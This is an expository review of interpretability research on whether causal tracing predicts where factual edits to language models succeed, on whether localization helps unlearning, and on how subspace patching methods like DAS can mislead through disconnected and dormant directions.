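The first number in each cell of the table below is the percentage of variation in rewrite score that the edit layer alone explains. The second is how many percentage points the tracing effect adds.

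| Editing problem | Fine-tuning, one layer | Fine-tuning, five layers | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | 75.6 + 0.2 | 77.5 + 0.2 | 94.7 + 0.1 | 67.7 + 0.1 |
| Tracing reversal | 6.7 + 0.0 | 75.1 + 0.1 | 29.4 + 1.5 | 21.2 + 0.6 |
| Fact erasure | 64.3 + 0.3 | 69.8 + 0.2 | 85.7 + 0.0 | 92.5 + 0.0 |
| Fact amplification | 38.3 + 1.0 | 42.4 + 1.1 | 88.0 + 0.0 | 90.5 + 0.1 |
| Fact forcing | 69.7 + 2.7 | 63.4 + 3.2 | 42.2 + 0.3 | 34.5 + 0.9 |

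(For one-layer fine-tuning on tracing reversal, a chart in the same paper has 29.4 instead of 6.7. Tracing adds at most 0.2 points either way.)

Tracing never adds more than 3.2 points, and the average over the twenty cells is about 0.6. The erasure row is perhaps the most surprising, because tracing adds at most 0.3 points there. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, one would expect it to help in removing that fact. Matching the number of edited layers to the number of restored ones made little difference.

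The tracing effect is visibly related to edit success only for fact forcing with fine-tuning. Taken alone, it explains about 10 per cent of the variation there, although most of this overlaps with what the layer already explains. Plots of the individual edits slope noticeably upward at many layers, with a lot of scatter. Hase and colleagues attribute the relationship to the noised input by elimination, since neither changing the target answer nor switching between raising and lowering a probability made much difference across the other problems.

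That may be right, but noise alone cannot be enough. ROME and MEMIT used the same noised inputs in fact forcing, yet tracing added only 0.3 and 0.9 points, respectively. For ROME, this is less than it added in tracing reversal, which has no noise in the input. In any case, the relationship is too weak to be useful. Even for fact forcing, Hase and colleagues conclude that it is better to ignore the trace and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

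### Robustness checks

The main result could depend on many particular choices, and Hase and colleagues varied most of them:

- With paraphrase, neighbourhood or overall score in place of rewrite score, tracing added at most 2.7, 2.0 and 1.7 points across all the problems and methods.
- When traces restored ten layers at a time instead of five, as in the original work, the largest addition was 3.1 points.
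- In GPT-2 XL, with edits at fourteen layers, tracing added at most 0.5 points for error injection and 2.1 for fact forcing. They did not run the other three problems on this model.
- On zsRE, the older question-answering benchmark, tracing alone explained 4.2 per cent of the variation in ROME's rewrite score and the edit layer alone explained 79.5.
- Using the tracing effect at the last subject token, where ROME makes its edit, produced no positive correlation at any layer.
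- Replacing causal tracing with zeroing, a different localization method, again gave correlations near zero.
- Restricting the data to facts with concentrated tracing effects left the result almost unchanged.

The zeroing check addresses the concern, raised in the previous section, that strong noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the fact. Hase and colleagues started from a clean run, set the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero in five adjacent layers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell. This check uses no noise, and it tests whether the activations are necessary, whereas tracing tests whether restoring them is sufficient. If noise explained the missing relationship between tracing effects and edit success, we might expect zeroing to reveal one, but it didn't.

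Tracing might fail to predict edit success because most facts are spread over so many layers that an edit at any layer changes part of the fact. To test this, Hase and colleagues selected the facts for which no more than three layers, apart from the peak itself, had at least half of the peak effect. Only 74 of the 652 facts qualified. For these, the edit layer explained 92.7 per cent of the variation in ROME's rewrite score, and adding tracing raised this to 92.9 per cent. These facts are only relatively concentrated, since traces that restore five layers at a time can't resolve anything very narrow, but tracing added almost nothing even where it was most likely to help.

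Even on average, which layer is best to edit depends on what one wants from the edit, apart from any question of where the fact is stored. An edit that changes an island's location can also leave the model describing the island as a university campus, a side effect that Meng and colleagues call essence drift. Hase and colleagues estimated this drift by having the unedited model complete "[subject] is a" five times and checking how much less probable these descriptions became after the edit. Edits to later layers generally caused less drift, while earlier layers mostly did better on the other scores. When essence drift was included, the curve of overall score by layer flattened and moved slightly towards the middle of the model.

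### Was there anything left to predict?

There is an obvious statistical objection to the headline numbers. ROME's average rewrite score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. If nearly every edit succeeds, tracing has no failures to predict, and a correlation near zero is what we would see whether or not tracing finds the right place. (Hase and colleagues did tune the methods to score no higher than 99 per cent, but this hardly lowers the ceiling.)

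The objection is a good one, and it also undermines the R² of 0.947 for the edit layer. Look at layer 28, the last one. ROME edits at the last subject token, and no attention layer remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt. Unless the prompt happens to end with the subject, an edit there should fail for every fact, wherever the fact is stored. Suppose eight layers score about 0.98 and the ninth scores about zero. The variance from that one gap would be

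(1/9) × (8/9) × 0.98² ≈ 0.095

We can compare this with the total variance. Hase and colleagues report that the layer-only regression had a root mean squared error of 0.073, so it left a variance of 0.073² ≈ 0.0053 unexplained. This is 5.3 per cent of the total, which is therefore about 0.10. A single failing layer would then account for about 95 per cent of the variance, almost exactly the share that the edit layer explains. So for ROME's rewrite score, the finding that the choice of layer matters far more than tracing shows little more than that the last layer does not work, and it does not show that layer 6 is much better than layer 17.

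Rewrite scores also varied little within each layer, differing from the layer's mean by only 0.02 on average. After accounting for the layer, tracing could have added at most 5.3 points to the explained variation, wherever the facts were stored.

The other scores and methods give tracing more room. These are the figures for error injection, in percentages of the variation:

| Score | Method | Explained by edit layer | Left unexplained | Added by tracing |
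|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | ROME | 94.7 | 5.3 | 0.1 |
| Rewrite | Fine-tuning, one layer | 75.6 | 24.4 | 0.2 |
| Rewrite | MEMIT | 67.7 | 32.3 | 0.1 |
| Paraphrase | ROME | 27.9 | 72.1 | 2.4 |
| Paraphrase | MEMIT | 24.6 | 75.4 | 2.3 |
| Neighbourhood | ROME | 1.1 | 98.9 | 0.5 |
| Overall | ROME | 62.0 | 38.0 | 0.9 |

A large unexplained share of the variance does not answer the objection if the variance itself is tiny, as it probably is for the neighbourhood score, whose averages were all around 0.9 or higher. The overall score is more informative. A fact's overall score differed from its layer's average by 0.11 on average, over five times as much as for the rewrite score. Most of this presumably comes from paraphrases, since rewrite and neighbourhood scores barely vary. Paraphrases make up a third of the overall score, so their typical deviation would be around 0.3. Some edits carry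 over to reworded prompts and many do not, and a good localization surely ought to predict which ones do.

Tracing adds a little more here, 2.4 points for ROME. But R² doesn't show the direction of a relationship, so a rise could mean that larger tracing effects go with worse edits. Hase and colleagues found a somewhat negative relationship at most layers for ROME's overall score. Using tracing to choose which facts to edit at a given layer would therefore, if anything, lead to slightly worse edits.

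The ceiling effect makes the usually quoted numbers, the correlation of −0.13 and the contrast between 0.947 and 0.016, much weaker evidence than they look. The conclusion that tracing does not predict edit success still holds, because the same result appears for paraphrases and for the overall score, where edits had plenty of room to differ.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, measured how much editing could improve if the layer were chosen separately for each fact. They edited facts at every layer of three models with R-ROME, a variant of ROME, and compared each fact's own best layer with the single layer that worked best for the whole dataset. On CounterFact, the best layer for each fact gave 100 per cent accuracy in all three models, while the best fixed layer gave 98.7 per cent in GPT-2 XL, 99.95 in LLaMA2-7B and 100 in Gemma3-12B. Even a perfect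 localization method could therefore have improved on the fixed layer by at most 1.3 points. This makes CounterFact nearly useless for testing whether localization helps if the aim is just to get the new answer to the edited prompt.

Choosing a separate layer for each fact could help more on WikiBio, another editing benchmark. In GPT-2 XL, the best layer for each fact gave 89.0 per cent, against 82.6 for the best fixed layer. In Gemma3-12B, the figures were 93.0 and 85.4. These gaps are upper limits, because some layers chosen after seeing the results will have done best by chance. On the same data, Datta and colleagues report 68.9 and 68.2 per cent when causal tracing selects the layer, which is worse than finding one good layer by trial and error and using it for every fact.

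### Could the traces be too noisy?

A weak correlation can also come from a poor measurement. If errors in the tracing effect are random, the correlation we observe is

observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

where reliability is the share of the variation in measured tracing effects that is real. With a reliability of a quarter, a true correlation of 0.5 would look like 0.25.

Some evidence suggests that traces of a single fact are unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring localization and editing, traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three prompts. The trace peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The example covers only one fact, and the prompts do not call for quite the same completion.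 Still, if a change of wording can move the peak by eight layers, it is hard to assign the fact itself to one layer.

This is a weaker defense of tracing than it may seem. The rewrite score measures the edit on the same CounterFact prompt that Hase and colleagues traced, so a trace that is specific to one wording should still have predicted the result for that wording. Random error shrinks a correlation towards zero, but it does not turn a solid positive correlation into the slightly negative ones they found for the overall score. Someone choosing an edit layer also has only the noisy trace to go on, and if tracing is too unreliable to show a relationship across 652 facts, it can't reliably pick the layer for a single fact.

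### How far the result extends

Hase and colleagues tested two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters, and warn that bigger models may behave differently. Their facts were short English prompts with a subject, a relation and an object, so other kinds of knowledge could show different patterns. They also used particular localization and editing methods, all at the level of whole layers. Datta and colleagues write that follow-up work has found the same weak relationship in additional models.

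The result also concerns only the choice of layer. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped with the choice of token, by pointing to the subject's last token. But the evidence for this is again a comparison of averages, and they note that a fact-by-fact regression over tokens would be stronger.

Some researchers have since stopped relying on tracing to choose which layer to edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but didn't match them exactly. They cited Hase and colleagues on this point and chose their edit layers by directly measuring which ones worked.

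## Why do edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little?

ROME could change GPT-J's answer at almost any layer, including layers where causal tracing had found little sign of the fact. The explanations on offer differ mainly in how much they blame tracing. Some treat its results as correct but irrelevant to editing, while others treat it as a poor localizer that a better method could replace. (Makelov and colleagues later suggested another possibility, that such edits work through a pathway the model hardly uses in ordinary runs.)

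### Contributing to an answer and controlling it

Hase and colleagues favour the view that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing looks for where activations carry information about a fact while the model runs, which need not be where changing the weights makes the model express a different fact. The traces may then be accurate, and the mistake was to expect them to show where to edit.

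This mostly redescribes the result without explaining why the two answers differ. As a toy example, suppose three MLP layers each add a fixed amount to the model's preference for "Seattle" over "Paris", and the total decides the answer. The total is 6, and we want to bring it to −4 by editing one layer.

| Layer | Contribution before | Contribution needed after editing this layer alone | Change |
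|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | −6 | −10 |
| 6 | 2 | −8 | −10 |
| 17 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

In a trace, restoring layer 5 would have the largest effect and restoring layer 17 would have none, because layer 5 contributes the most to the total and layer 17 contributes nothing. But the edit has to lower the total by 10 whichever layer we change, so layer 17 is as easy to edit as layer 5.

ROME similarly searches for a new output vector with all the other layers in place, so the vector it finds already compensates for whatever they add. This procedure doesn't require the edited layer to have held the old fact.

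The toy model also suggests why tracing did not help with erasing facts. To remove the preference for Seattle, we could subtract 6 at layer 17 and leave layers 5 and 6 adding their 4 and 2. The model would stop outputting "Seattle", but the old information would still be there, and further training might bring it back. Later work on unlearning has tested a similar prediction.

### Can one layer override the others?

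Hase and colleagues propose a similar idea, which they summarise as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They suggest that an edit to one layer can override information that builds up over five or ten other layers, either before or after it. This goes beyond Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

Hase and colleagues also point out a difficulty, which they leave unresolved. In a real transformer, unlike in our toy model, each layer depends on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers around badly damages the model. So it should matter where a piece of information enters the residual stream.

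The difficulty seems less serious for ROME. Swapping two layers makes each process inputs unlike those it received in training, whereas ROME searches for a vector that works with the existing later layers. As expected, some layers are still worse places to edit. But the override hypothesis requires only that a suitable vector exist in most layers, which is a much weaker condition than the layers being interchangeable.

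In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) provide more direct evidence about how much the order of layers matters for recalling a fact. They looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject before the model can answer, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each of two models, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

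Take their example "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". The method has two steps:

1. Copy the activations at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all later layers, so that no further processing of her name takes place. Find the earliest layer at which the model still answers "German".
2. Find out which of the layers up to that point can be skipped. A skipped layer receives activations from a run about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, while Merkel's activations jump over it to the next layer in the set. Starting from the bottom, make each jump as long as possible without losing "German".

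The first step stopped at layer 4.6 on average in LLaMA and layer 8.0 in Qwen, so both models had usually finished the necessary processing early. Several layers took part, but a third of the LLaMA paths and 79 per cent of the Qwen paths skipped at least one layer.

Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without the upper limit from the first step. For about four fifths of the prompts in each model, they found a second set of layers that also produced the right answer. On average, these alternative paths ended much later, at layer 13.9 in LLaMA and 18.1 in Qwen, and skipped 6.5 and 10.4 layers, respectively. For about a third of the prompts, the early part of one path could be joined to the late part of the other. This is much more flexibility than the layer-swapping result suggests, at least at the subject's tokens.

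They suggest that the mismatch arises because recall takes several steps, and an edit succeeds if it intervenes at a necessary step, whether or not the model stores the fact there. They ran no edits to test this, and it cannot be the whole explanation. If LLaMA has usually finished processing the subject by layer 5, a middle layer is not a necessary step for most facts. Yet ROME also succeeded at layers 13, 17, 21 and 25 of GPT-J. Either GPT-J recalls facts much later than LLaMA does, or edits can work at steps that are not necessary.

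In another experiment, they let the model process the subject through the whole path, then overwrote the subject's activations in the later layers with those from the other run. Both models lost the right answer in over 99 per cent of cases. So the rest of the model still depends on the activations at the subject's position, even after the subject needs no more processing. A layer that adds nothing to the fact can still write to that position, and attention will carry the result to the end of the prompt. This would let an edit succeed at a layer with a negligible tracing effect, although the experiment doesn't show how late in the model this remains possible.

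The redundancy may be partly a product of the search method. When Hochman and colleagues stopped feeding activations from the other run into the skipped layers, LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9. They also caution that the model may not use these paths in ordinary runs. This matters less for editing than for explaining normal recall, because an edit can use a path that the model has but does not normally need.

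### The case for ROME's authors

Meng and colleagues do not appear to have published a rebuttal. Hase and colleagues thank two of them, Kevin Meng and David Bau, for helpful discussions of the methods and conclusions, so those two knew of the criticism before it was published.

Tracing can be defended on the grounds that it drew attention to the subject's last token and helped to reveal the role of early and middle MLP layers there. Hase and colleagues accept both points and still consider tracing a reasonable way to study where a model's activations carry factual information. But attention layers can also have large tracing effects, so the choice of MLP layers rested partly on editing experiments.

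ROME also edited the same layer for every fact, so the method did not require each fact to be easiest to edit at its own tracing peak. Meng and colleagues describe factual associations in their abstract as "localized, directly-editable computations". If "localized" means a broad band of MLP layers acting on the subject's last token, most of that description is consistent with the later criticism.

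Successful editing does not confirm the localization from causal tracing, because an edit that also works at layers with little tracing effect is a weak test of it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2024) gives an example in which optimal edits at random locations do as well as aligning the full model.

### Would a better localizer help?

The remaining explanation is that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and that a more precise method would find better places. Hase and colleagues allow for this possibility, since they think interpretability will probably help with editing at some point.

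*Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) takes this approach and replaces whole layers with neurons, meaning single entries of an MLP layer's hidden vector. Its method, FiNE, gives each neuron a score:

score = activation at the last token of the prompt × direct effect of the neuron's output weights on the answer's logit

For each fact, FiNE picks the highest-scoring neurons from all layers except the last few and learns a vector to add to the output weights of each one. On a set of counterfactual edits to GPT-J, FiNE succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time, against 99.2 for ROME. The methods differed more in locality, the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. FiNE scored 84.2 per cent, MEMIT 53.2 and ROME 37.4. Text from the FiNE-edited model was more repetitive, with a fluency score of 545.7, against 600.0 for ROME and 612.3 for the unedited model.

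ROME's score looks surprisingly low, given that it left 75.4 per cent of neighbouring facts intact on CounterFact, but the two benchmarks test nearly opposite things. CounterFact keeps the relation and changes the subject, whereas fewer than 1 per cent of the locality prompts in this test change the subject, and most cover a different fact about the same subject. For example, after an edit that moves the next Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, a model edited with ROME may also give Los Angeles as the previous host city.

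We would expect a ROME edit to affect answers to other questions about the same subject, because ROME's key depends on the subject's name and not on the question. FiNE chooses its neurons at the end of the prompt, where the model has read both the subject and the relation. FiNE's better locality may therefore come from the choice of token and the form of the update, so we can't tell from the comparison whether tracing had picked the wrong layer.

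One comparison in the same experiment does keep the update fixed. When FiNE's update was applied to neurons chosen by an older localization method, knowledge neurons, the success rate fell from 99.8 to 66.6 per cent, so the choice of neurons clearly mattered. But FiNE's score selects neurons by how strongly they push the model towards its present answer. This is close to measuring how much control they offer over the output, so a high-scoring neuron may not store the fact.

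### Looking up a fact and reading it out

Selecting components by their effect on the output may be the wrong way to replace a fact thoroughly. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that extract it and turn it into an answer. Changing only the extraction components could leave the old fact available when the question is asked in any other format.

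They compared the two in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One set of tests used 1,567 athletes, each of whom plays one of three sports. They trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and took the lookup layers to be those where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such probes, so for that dataset they first found the components that act directly on the answer's logits, and then the MLP layers with the largest effect through those components. They fine-tuned only the selected components, and kept the number of parameters the same across the lookup, tracing and random selections.

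Guo and colleagues found that edits guided by causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, which supports the doubts about tracing. Edits to the lookup layers held up much better when the question changed form. The researchers edited which sport the model associated with each of 16 or 64 athletes, then tested it with multiple-choice questions. The lookup-layer edits beat edits based on other localizations by more than 40 per cent at producing the new answer.

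They also checked whether the old facts had survived by retraining each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and testing it on the other half. This recovered as much as 63 per cent of the supposedly forgotten information after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. Probes could also still detect the old sport almost perfectly in the early layers of models whose edits were guided by tracing.

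This roughly matches the override hypothesis, which predicts that an edit can change the answer while the old fact remains. The probe result is weaker evidence than it looks, because an edit to a later layer cannot alter the activations in earlier ones. The retraining result does not have this problem, but it comes from just one of the editing tasks. In the others, the old facts were either too easy or too hard to recover, regardless of which components had been edited. Guo and colleagues edited the models by fine-tuning, so we cannot assume that ROME's edits would behave the same way.

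The researchers present their findings as a more nuanced answer to Hase and colleagues. The findings do add nuance about robustness, but they do not show that each fact has its own best layer. The lookup layers for the athletes were the ones that worked for the whole task, much as ROME's layer was chosen for all facts together. When the researchers edited 64 CounterFact facts in four batches, hoping to exploit different locations for different facts, the multiple-choice results were only marginally more robust.

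Guo and colleagues' lookup layers have the same role that Meng and colleagues proposed for the middle MLP layers in their work on ROME. The new results count against using causal tracing to choose components automatically, but they fit the mechanism that Meng and colleagues inferred with its help.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about removing knowledge. It identifies vectors in a model's weights that encode particular concepts, and finds that existing unlearning methods barely change these vectors and instead mostly suppress them when the model runs. Directly ablating the vectors removes the associated knowledge and makes the model less susceptible to adversarial prompts.

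### Experiments with a known location

All these comparisons are limited because nobody knows where the model stores the facts. If a localization method fails to help, it may have found the wrong place, or finding the right place may not matter. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, separated these explanations by deciding in advance where a model would store new information.

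They used question-and-answer pairs about fictitious authors and two models, LLaMA3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct. An ordinary first test had already gone badly for localization. Three existing methods each picked a tenth of the MLP value vectors (the output weights of single neurons) for unlearning, and a random tenth gave a better balance between forgetting and retention than any of them. The controlled experiment then went as follows:

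1. Train the model on the authors it should remember, using all its weights.
2. Pick a random 10 per cent of the value vectors and train only those on the authors it should later forget.
3. Unlearn these authors by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10 per cent.

The table gives the balance between forgetting and retention over the course of unlearning, where higher is better.

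| Unlearning method | LLaMA, other vectors | LLaMA, true location | OLMo, other vectors | OLMo, true location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA (gradient ascent) | 0.586 | 0.593 | 0.609 | 0.605 |
| NPO (preference optimization) | 0.625 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| DPO (preference optimization) | 0.497 | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.568 |
| RMU (scrambles representations) | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.437 | 0.439 |

The true location did better in four of the eight comparisons and worse in the other four. None of the differences was statistically significant, and a second measure gave similar results.

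Unlearning from the model's final output might be too indirect to benefit from knowing the location, so Lee and colleagues instead trained the MLP outputs at every layer to match those of the model from step 1, which had never seen the authors to be forgotten. Changing the wrong vectors worked about as well as changing the right ones, so perfect localization did not help even when the target was the model's internal state.

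This is strong evidence against one version of the idea that a better localizer would solve the problem. But both sets of vectors were drawn from across the model, so almost every layer would contain some of each. An MLP layer adds up the contributions of its neurons, so other neurons in the same layer can cancel what the trained ones add. The experiment shows that the choice of neurons can be flexible, but it provides little evidence about the choice of layer.

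In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) also planted information in known weights, but found that location mattered. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. They split these people into six groups and restricted training on each group's details to that group's own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. The models were then to forget the details of three groups and retain those of the other three.

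They then measured how well the size or direction of each weight's change during unlearning identified the weights that held the forgotten details. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SimNPO, the best of three existing methods, made the model forget well but scored only 0.515 for email addresses in the smaller model. Another of the three was AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME and MEMIT. A simple method scored 0.915, but its score was bound to be high because it could change only the correct weights.

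Boglioni and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on other people's details and then prompted them up to 200 times for each forgotten person. The method given the location of the correct weights leaked the fewest email addresses. MemFlex, the third existing method, and AlphaEdit leaked many, and SimNPO fell in between. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the method given the location.

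Lee and colleagues and *LACUNA* appear to conflict partly because they measured different things. Lee and colleagues compared forgetting with retention but did not test whether retraining could bring the forgotten facts back. In *LACUNA*, the correct location seemed to help most on that test. Both results make sense if an edit can suppress a fact from many places but delete it from only a few. But the method given the correct weights also had a different training objective from its rivals, so its advantage may not come from location alone. One could test this by giving the same method an equally large random set of weights, as Lee and colleagues did, and then trying to recover the facts.

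Both experiments also forced the information into chosen weights, which ordinary training does not do. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in ordinary dense models may not be very localized, in which case even an excellent localizer would have no small region to find.

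## How can patching a subspace mislead?

The same MLP layer may handle landmarks, grammar and arithmetic, and a single neuron may also serve several purposes, so neither is likely to match one piece of information exactly. Many researchers instead expect a model to represent a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons. The idea goes back to work on neural networks in the 1980s, and researchers now call a version of it the linear representation hypothesis. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that, if this is right, patching one neuron is a special case of patching a direction, where the direction lies along that neuron's axis.

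### Patching along a direction

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) passes, with a sum of 1.88.

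Suppose we run the network on (0, 1) and want it to answer "true", as if the first input were 1. Overwriting the first neuron with its value from a run on (1, 1) gives the activation (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 1.54, and the network still answers "false". Each neuron mixes the two inputs, but the direction (0.94, 0.34) holds only the first. Patching along that direction with the value from the same run gives (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, and the answer becomes "true".

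In general, let v be a direction of length 1, and let a and b be the activations of the same component on prompts A and B. The projections p_A = v·a and p_B = v·b measure how far each activation extends along v. Patching from A into B along v gives

patched activation = b + (p_A − p_B)v

This replaces b's component along v with a's and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. In the example, p_A is 1 and p_B is 0, so the patch adds v to b. To patch several directions at once, we make them the columns of a matrix V, with each column of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The patched activation is then b + VVᵀ(a − b).

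### How DAS finds a direction

A real model has too many directions to try one by one. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns a direction, starting from a hypothesis about the algorithm the model follows.

Geiger and colleagues' main example was a small network that had learned to compare two pairs of objects. It should answer "true" if both pairs match or if neither does. A natural algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and finally compares the two results. To look for the left result inside the network, DAS does the following:

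1. Take two inputs, say (A, A, B, B) and (C, D, E, E), and use the algorithm to work out what should happen if the first input had the second one's left result. The left pair would no longer match while the right pair still did, so the answer should change from "true" to "false".
2. Run the network on both inputs, and patch a candidate subspace from the second run into the first.
3. Adjust the subspace so that the patched output moves closer to the answer from step 1, without changing the network's weights.
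4. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs.

DAS learns a rotation of the activation space and patches the first few rotated coordinates. Researchers choose the number of coordinates in advance. An implementation can save computation by learning only the directions it will patch, as *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, does.

The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. With 16 neurons in each layer and eight dimensions for each of the two results, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. The best alignment with groups of whole neurons reached 0.73, and chance was about 0.50. DAS did not score highly for every variable Geiger and colleagues tested. IIA stayed near 0.5 when they looked for a subspace that held the identity of the first object. They concluded that the network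 "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm".

A perfect score did not always show what a subspace represented. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for whether the first word implies the second. But when they searched inside that subspace, they found that it split almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, so it encoded the words' identities rather than the relation between them.

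In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended the method to learn the size of the subspace as well, and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to determine whether a price lay between two bounds. IIA reached 0.90 for a variable recording whether the price was above the lower bound, and 0.86 for an algorithm that checked both bounds. Two other algorithms that would solve the task reached only 0.70 and 0.72. The paper argues that a perfect IIA would mean researchers had "positively identified a correct causal structure in the model", though perhaps not the only correct one.

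Researchers still read the score this way. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) takes a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes the same assumption more critically, saying that researchers treat a DAS alignment with a low training loss as sufficient evidence. But that loss depends only on the output after the patch, so it does not show whether the network uses the subspace without the patch.

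Both DAS papers tested for related problems by running DAS on untrained networks. DAS could not raise IIA above chance in small untrained networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. On an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, the extended method reached at most 69 per cent, close to the 66 per cent from always guessing the more common answer, and this alignment failed completely when the researchers changed the prompts. They concluded that DAS had exploited chance structure, and that very large models might be more prone to this. These checks rule out some kinds of overfitting, but they do not cover the case where a trained model holds a feature in one place and DAS searches in another.

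### How one direction can borrow from two

Makelov and colleagues start from two conditions that a patch along v must meet to work. First, the activations for the two prompts must have different components along v, because otherwise p_A − p_B is zero and the patch does nothing. Second, moving the activation along v must be able to change the output in the intended way. A direction can meet both conditions even if the model doesn't use it to carry the feature, because v can get the first property from one direction and the second from another, and the model may not use either of them for the task.

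The first property can come from a causally disconnected direction, which is one along which changes never affect the output. Any direction in the nullspace of an MLP layer's down-projection W is an example. The second property can come from a dormant direction. Replacing an activation's component along a dormant direction with the value from another real input almost never changes the output noticeably, but some other value would change it substantially. Both definitions extend to subspaces with more dimensions.

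Let n be a disconnected direction in this nullspace along which the two prompts differ, and let r be a dormant direction at right angles to it. Both have length 1. We patch along their sum, rescaled to length 1:

v = (n + r)/√2

Because r is dormant, we assume that both activations extend equally far along it, so r·a = r·b. (This is slightly stricter than the definition, which also allows differences along r that do not matter to the output.) Write g for the gap between the prompts along n, so that g = n·a − n·b. The difference in projections on v then comes entirely from n:

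p_A − p_B = g/√2

Substituting this into the patching formula gives

patched activation = b + (g/√2)v = b + (g/2)n + (g/2)r

The layer multiplies this by W. Since Wn = 0, its output is

Wb + (g/2)Wr

The second term is new. Its size depends on the gap between the two prompts along n, even though n does not affect anything later in the model. Its effect depends on r, even though r does not distinguish the prompts. Patching along n alone would not change the output because W removes n, and patching along r alone would not change it because the prompts have the same value there. Patching both as a two-dimensional subspace would also leave the output unchanged, because it would replace each component with the same component from the other prompt. Patching along v has an effect only because v combines n and r, so a difference along n shifts the activation along r.

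Equal weights give the largest effect. If v combines n and r at an angle α, so that v = n cos α + r sin α, the patch moves the activation along r by

g cos α sin α = (g/2) sin 2α

This is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals half the gap. The patch can therefore have a large effect only if the prompts differ a lot along n or the output is sensitive to r. The proof of these results assumes that a suitable pair of directions exists.

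### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues built a toy network that copies its input. It takes a number x, computes the hidden vector (x, 0, x) and multiplies it by the output weights (0, 2, 1). The output is 0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x.

The first unit varies with the input, but its output weight is zero, so it is causally disconnected. The second unit is dormant because it is always 0 on real inputs but would affect the output at any other value. The third unit carries the signal.

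Now run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x′ = 5. The hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, their projections are 1/√2 and 5/√2, so the patch adds

(4/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0)

This gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. The table compares this with other patches between the same two runs.

| What we patch | Hidden vector | Output |
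|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Difference of the first two units | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

The signal from the input to the output never passes through either of the first two units. Yet patching along their sum, from any input into any other, gives exactly the output we would expect from replacing x. Its IIA would therefore be perfect, and the output alone can't distinguish it from the third unit.

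The fact that the patched vector is unusual does little to distinguish this patch from patching the third unit, which gives (1, 0, 5). No real input produces that vector either, because the first and third units always agree. The difference is that each unit in (1, 0, 5) has a value it takes on some real input, whereas the second unit never reaches 2 without the patch. But this difference depends on treating the three units as the natural parts of the network. After a suitable rotation, the sum direction appears to carry the signal, a problem that became central to the reply from the DAS side.

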